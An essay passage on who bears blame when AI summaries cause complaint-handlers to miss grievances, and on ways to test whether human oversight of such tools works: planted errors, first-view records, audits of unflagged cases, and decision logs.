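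Blame depends on what the ombudsman could reasonably have done. At two minutes a page, the three-page covering letter takes six minutes to read and the whole file takes two hours. If the scheme allows forty minutes for each complaint, she had time to read the covering letter. It is the obvious place to look for what a customer wants, so she deserves some blame for missing the frozen account. The letter about the customer's illness is on page 41. She could have found it only by exceeding the target or by happening on it while leafing through the file. If the summary also omits that letter, much more of the blame for missing it belongs to the people who set the target.

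The ombudsman can therefore deserve blame for the first omission and very little for the second, even though the file and signature are the same. Signing the decision doesn't by itself determine how much blame the ombudsman deserves. Nor is the ombudsman merely a scapegoat, because six minutes of reading would have been enough to find the first omission.

### What the scheme and the vendor owe

Blaming the scheme or the vendor does not excuse the ombudsman, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide among them. If a vendor hides a fault and an ombudsman fails to read a three-page letter, both have done something wrong, and neither failing reduces the other. Compensation is different, because the customer can recover her loss only once and somebody has to decide who pays.

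The scheme chose the tool, set the time for each file and told staff how far to rely on the summaries. It must also defend the result. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, although AI sometimes makes this harder. Cofone's example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims.

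Schemes often can't see inside the software they use, since according to Sargeant most of the AI in use in the UK's justice system runs on general-purpose commercial models, whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. But a scheme can still test how a model behaves, for example by giving it old complaints that contain two grievances and counting how often the summary mentions only one. A scheme that has never run such a test can't claim that nobody could have known the summaries left grievances out.

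The vendor's share of the blame depends on what it knew and what it said. If its own tests showed that the tool often drops a second grievance near the end of a letter, and it sold the tool as giving "complete" summaries, it deserves a large part of the blame, even though the complainant has no contract with it and would struggle to hold it to account. If the vendor reported the fault and the scheme's managers never told staff, most of that blame moves to the managers. The company that made the underlying model is usually less to blame than the vendor, because it may not know that anyone uses the model for complaints. It should at least tell its customers when it changes the model, because a change can invalidate earlier tests.

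Only the scheme and the vendor can see a pattern in the tool's errors. Suppose the tool drops a grievance in 2% of 10,000 complaints a year, and 50 ombudsmen decide 200 complaints each. Each ombudsman will sign about four decisions that miss a grievance. An ombudsman who learns about one of the four will probably think of it as a slip, apologise and read the next letter more carefully. She cannot know that her colleagues have signed nearly 200 others. If the bank customer proves that the summary left out her frozen account, the ombudsman can deal with her complaint, but the scheme has to look for the rest.

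## Testing whether people really decided

A signature on the bank complaint shows who must answer for the decision, but not whether that person would have noticed a mistake in the AI's summary. A scheme could test this, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether human oversight is effective, sustainable or calibrated (meaning that reviewers trust the tool about as much as it deserves). Policy and judicial guidance nevertheless treat oversight as the main safeguard. The Sargeant policy brief adds that existing evaluations hardly record how much time oversight takes or whether people can keep it up under pressure. The public evidence therefore can't settle whether oversight works.

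### Ten cases out of 200

The easiest figure for a body to produce is how often its staff agree with the software. Suppose the software suggests outcomes for 200 complaints and gets 95% of them right.

| Reviewer | Suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Accepts everything | 200 | 0 | 190 |
| Rejects ten at random | 190 | 0.5 on average | 181 on average |

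A perfect reviewer agrees with the software 95% of the time and a rubber stamp 100%, so they differ in only ten cases, and the scheme doesn't know which ten. The third reviewer also agrees 95% of the time but makes more mistakes than the software. As *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either, so someone has to read cases as well as calculate these rates.

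A simpler warning sign, from software engineering, is an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), that operator is not reviewing, whatever the official procedure states. This conclusion is fair only after enough cases. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that an investigator's first 20 suggestions were all correct (0.95²⁰), so the investigator may have been right to accept them all. After 200 suggestions, that chance is about one in 28,000.

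### Recording a first view

A scheme can ask investigators to record a provisional outcome before they see the software's suggestion. It can then count how often the two differ and how often investigators switch to the software's answer. Suppose they differ in 60 of 500 complaints, and investigators switch in 45 of those 60. The suggestion clearly influenced them, but they may have been right to switch. To find out, the scheme would need experienced colleagues to decide the 60 complaints afresh without seeing either answer.

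This test can't detect anything the software did earlier. If the investigator forms her first view from a summary that leaves out the frozen account, her view will match the suggestion and both will omit the account. To avoid this, she would have to start from the customer's letter and the bank's reply. At ten minutes per complaint, 500 complaints would take about 83 hours. Staff also know when they are in the sample and may take more care than usual.

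### Deciding some cases without the aid

A scheme can also withhold the suggestion in a random share of cases, as the Dane County bail trial did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a 5.6-point rise in agreement in that trial, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect was probably between about 2 and 10 points.

To detect an effect that small, a scheme would need many cases. It would need about 850 complaints in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 76%. A large ombudsman could handle that many in weeks, but the test isn't practical for a panel that hears 200 complaints a year. The test also measures only the average effect, so it can miss good and bad changes that cancel out. Staff who have used summaries for years may also be out of practice at reading whole files, which would make the aid look better than it is.

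Canada's immigration department, IRCC, runs a related, ongoing check, though it decides applications rather than disputes. Its software approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applicants, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department sends a percentage of the applications the software would clear to full human review instead. The briefing reports that eligibility checks on simple files are 87% faster with the system, but does not state how often the human reviewers disagreed with it.

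IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a similar check on tools for work permits, and claims that it "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools". Agreement between officers and software can't ensure that. Officers wrote the rules for these tools, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, so the rules and the people checking them may share a bias. The check also covers only favourable findings. If the software sent an applicant to the queue for complex cases, and an officer took this as a hint and refused the application, that refusal would never enter the sample.

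The department tries to prevent this by training officers to ignore the sorting and explaining in its manual that the queues provide no guidance on risk. It could test whether the training works by hiding the queue from some officers and comparing their refusal rates with those of officers who see it.

### Planting errors

When colleagues decide a sample of complaints afresh, someone still has to settle which decision was right, and experts may disagree. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians each rated the same 50 decisions by a medical AI. Their agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement on whether a decision was unacceptable was 0.04. Complaints staff may agree more than clinicians do, but a scheme should have several people decide each audited case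 separately before it treats one auditor's answer as correct.

Planted errors largely avoid this problem, because whoever plants an error knows what it is. A trainer could take closed files, delete one grievance from each summary, and ask investigators to check the summaries as they normally would. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test as one option. It is called "mystery shopping", and in it an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

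Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. Their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% range, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 39% to 78%. With a sample this small, the scheme can't tell whether its reviewers miss one error in five or three in five. If they caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%, though it would be somewhat wider if a few unusually careful or careless people did most of the checking.

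The test also needs accurate summaries, because a reviewer who objects to every summary would catch all 20 errors. It only shows whether reviewers catch the kinds of error the trainer planted. If the trainer only deletes whole grievances, for example, the test won't show whether staff would notice a summary that adopts the bank's wording. Reviewers who recognise the exercise will probably read more carefully than usual, so the test is more likely to overstate their performance than understate it.

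Planting errors in live complaints would be more realistic, but a missed one could cost somebody £9,000. A software fault at the American child maltreatment hotline created such a test by accident. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, staff referred 66% of the reports that their screens marked as mandatory for investigation. They still referred 57% of those marked only because of the fault. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't measure, so the 57% is not an error rate. Staff did better when the fault made scores too low. Among reports that should have been marked as mandatory, they referred about the same share however low the score on the screen.

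The study suggests that staff coped partly because they had learned the job before they had the tool. It also suggests that a summary of the records might have discouraged them from opening the originals, which is a risk for complaints staff who work from summaries.

### Auditing the complaints nobody read

None of these tests detects a serious complaint that the software left in the ordinary queue. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so a scheme could have excellent reviewers and still miss these complaints. Reviewers have to read a sample of the unflagged files to check for them.

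In the 10,000-complaint example, 80 serious complaints lay among 8,360 unflagged ones. If an auditor reads 300 at random, the expected number of serious ones is:

300 × 80 ÷ 8,360 = 2.9

The chance of finding none is:

(1 − 80 ÷ 8,360)³⁰⁰ = 0.056, or about 6%

(The exact figure is 5.3%, because the auditor won't draw the same file twice.)

The audit takes 150 hours at half an hour a file and gives a rough answer. If an auditor finds three serious complaints, the queue probably holds between about 17 and 240. Even if the auditor finds none, the queue could still hold roughly 80, so a manager should not report that the tool misses nothing.

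The auditor could look first where mistakes are likely. Suppose 40 of the 80 missed complaints are among the 1,000 files that scored just below the threshold. Reading 300 of those files would turn up about 12. But the software scored the other 40 well below the threshold, perhaps because the customers wrote in an unusual way, and the auditor can find those only by sampling the rest of the queue.

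Rejected complaints also need a separate sample. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment processes in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. If a complaints body worked this way and audited only the complaints it took up, it would find only careful decisions.

### Reasons for agreeing

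*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record a reason whether they agree or disagree with a recommendation, and that somebody audit a sample of the agreements. By contrast, officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool, which recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action, have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The campaign group argues that this pushes officials towards accepting recommendations.

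According to an ICO decision notice, the Home Office said that IPIC only provides recommendations, that staff can accept or reject each one, and that there are no targets for either. Like the Catalan rule, the Home Office's rule still makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. It also leaves auditors unable to tell whether some officials thought before accepting, because lawyers quoted by Privacy International report that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

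Written reasons can show that an investigator cited a document that isn't in the file, or one that supports the opposite conclusion. They are weaker evidence of what persuaded her, because she can find a reason after accepting the AI's suggestion. They also can't reveal a gap she didn't notice.

### A tribunal that checked itself

No complaints body appears to have published a planted-error test of the people who review its AI's output. The closest large study, which did not involve AI, examined human quality checks at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, a quasi-judicial body that hears appeals over veterans' benefits.

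The Board randomly picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for an extra review by staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues examined records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*. Because the selection was random, reviewed decisions should have fared better on appeal than unreviewed ones if the review worked. But veterans appealed both groups at about the same rate, and the court sent both back about equally often (Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019)).

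The Board told Congress that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions in which its reviewers had found no error, the court sent nearly three-quarters of them back. People mostly appeal when they see something to object to, so that rate can't be applied to every decision that passed review, but it suggests that the Board defined accuracy generously. David Ames, who once ran the review office and co-wrote the study, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number" and said that talented attorneys had been wasted on it.

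The Board had an interest in a high accuracy rate, because the rate also measured its performance. A scheme that tests the people who review its AI's output would have the same interest, particularly if it had told the public that people check everything. Someone outside the management line should choose the cases, define in advance what counts as an error, and keep the results.

*VA Disability Benefits* (2023), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also found that the Board had lost data, so auditors couldn't verify its accuracy rate for two of four years. The Board has since begun requiring judges to reply in writing when reviewers report an error, which at least shows whether anyone acted on the finding.

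### Time to read

About 90 judges at the Board used to decide some 50,000 cases a year, or roughly two and a half each per working day. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* describes years of "fits and starts" as three American agencies tried to balance quantity against quality. AI may not ease that pressure, even when it saves time. Sargeant cites research by Bruff and Groves on transcription tools in social care, which found that managers raised caseload targets when the tools saved time. A reviewer who passes a planted-error test may later have less time for each file, so a scheme should repeat the test whenever it changes its targets.

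Reading time is easy to record, but like a log of opened pages, it can only show that somebody did not read a file properly, and cannot confirm that they did. A scheme could still compare the usual reading time with the time a careful colleague needs for the same file. If most staff take a fifth of that time, the target they have to meet is a more likely explanation than individual laziness.

### What the log must contain

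To investigate a missed grievance, a later reviewer has to reconstruct what the panel saw, in the order the members saw it.

| Field | What it can show in the bank complaint |
|---|---|
| Original electronic documents, with dates of arrival | Whether the letter about the frozen account was there when the software ran |
| Software version, settings and exact instruction | Whether an update or a badly worded instruction caused the gap |
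| Category, score and threshold on that day | Why the complaint went to its queue |
| Summary and list of issues before anyone edited them | Whether the software or a person dropped the frozen account |
| Search text and the full ranking, including results not displayed | Where the 25 decisions for customers came in the ranking |
| Documents each member opened, when and for how long | Whether anyone opened page 41, and whether they had read the summary first |
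| Any first view, with the time | Whether the suggestion came before or after it |
| Each edit, acceptance and rejection, with a name and reason | Who approved the summary, and on what basis |
| Later questions to the software, with its answers | Whether the panel asked about missing grievances |

The ICO expects organisations to log when a person overrides an AI decision, and why. In this case an override log would be blank, because nobody overrode anything. The most useful record is the unedited summary, which a scheme can store automatically at almost no cost.

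A scheme can test the log itself by giving 20 closed complaints to somebody who didn't work on them and asking that person to reconstruct from the log what each panel member saw. If a field is missing, the person won't be able to reconstruct that detail. It is better to find these gaps in an exercise than two years later, when the vendor has withdrawn the model and nobody can rerun it.

### Cost, surveillance and secrecy

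The obvious objection to these tests is the time they take. For a scheme with 10,000 complaints a year, 500 first views would take 83 hours, 200 readings of planted files at forty minutes each would take 133, and the audit of 300 unflagged files would take 150. The total is 366 hours, or about two minutes per complaint, plus the time to prepare the files and judge the disagreements. If AI summaries saved 23 minutes a case, as in the Home Office pilot, those 366 hours would be just under a tenth of the time saved. A small panel can't spread the work over as many complaints, but several panels that use the same product could share one set of planted files.

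Ombudsmen and tribunal members may also object to surveillance. They are supposed to decide without pressure from managers, and a record of every page they open gives managers a new way to apply it. When GAO recommended that the Board of Veterans' Appeals study how consistent its judges were, the Board made a related argument, that judges should be independent and outcomes should vary with the facts. GAO still considers the recommendation valid.

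The Board's argument is somewhat persuasive against a target for consistent outcomes, but less so against a test of whether members notice a missing letter, because nobody tells them what to conclude from the letter. A scheme can also limit the intrusion by publishing only pooled results and keeping individual scores out of appraisals. Twenty planted errors are too few to rank people anyway, given how wide the range is. But a pooled figure can hide one member who never opens a file, so each member should at least see their own result in private.

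Secrecy of deliberation is harder to protect. First views are provisional, and a customer who learned that the ombudsman had initially favoured her would want to know what changed. If members expect their first views to come out, they may write something noncommittal, and the test won't show what they really thought. The scheme could store first views separately from the case file, use them only for statistics and delete them after a fixed period. It couldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court might order disclosure before they are deleted.
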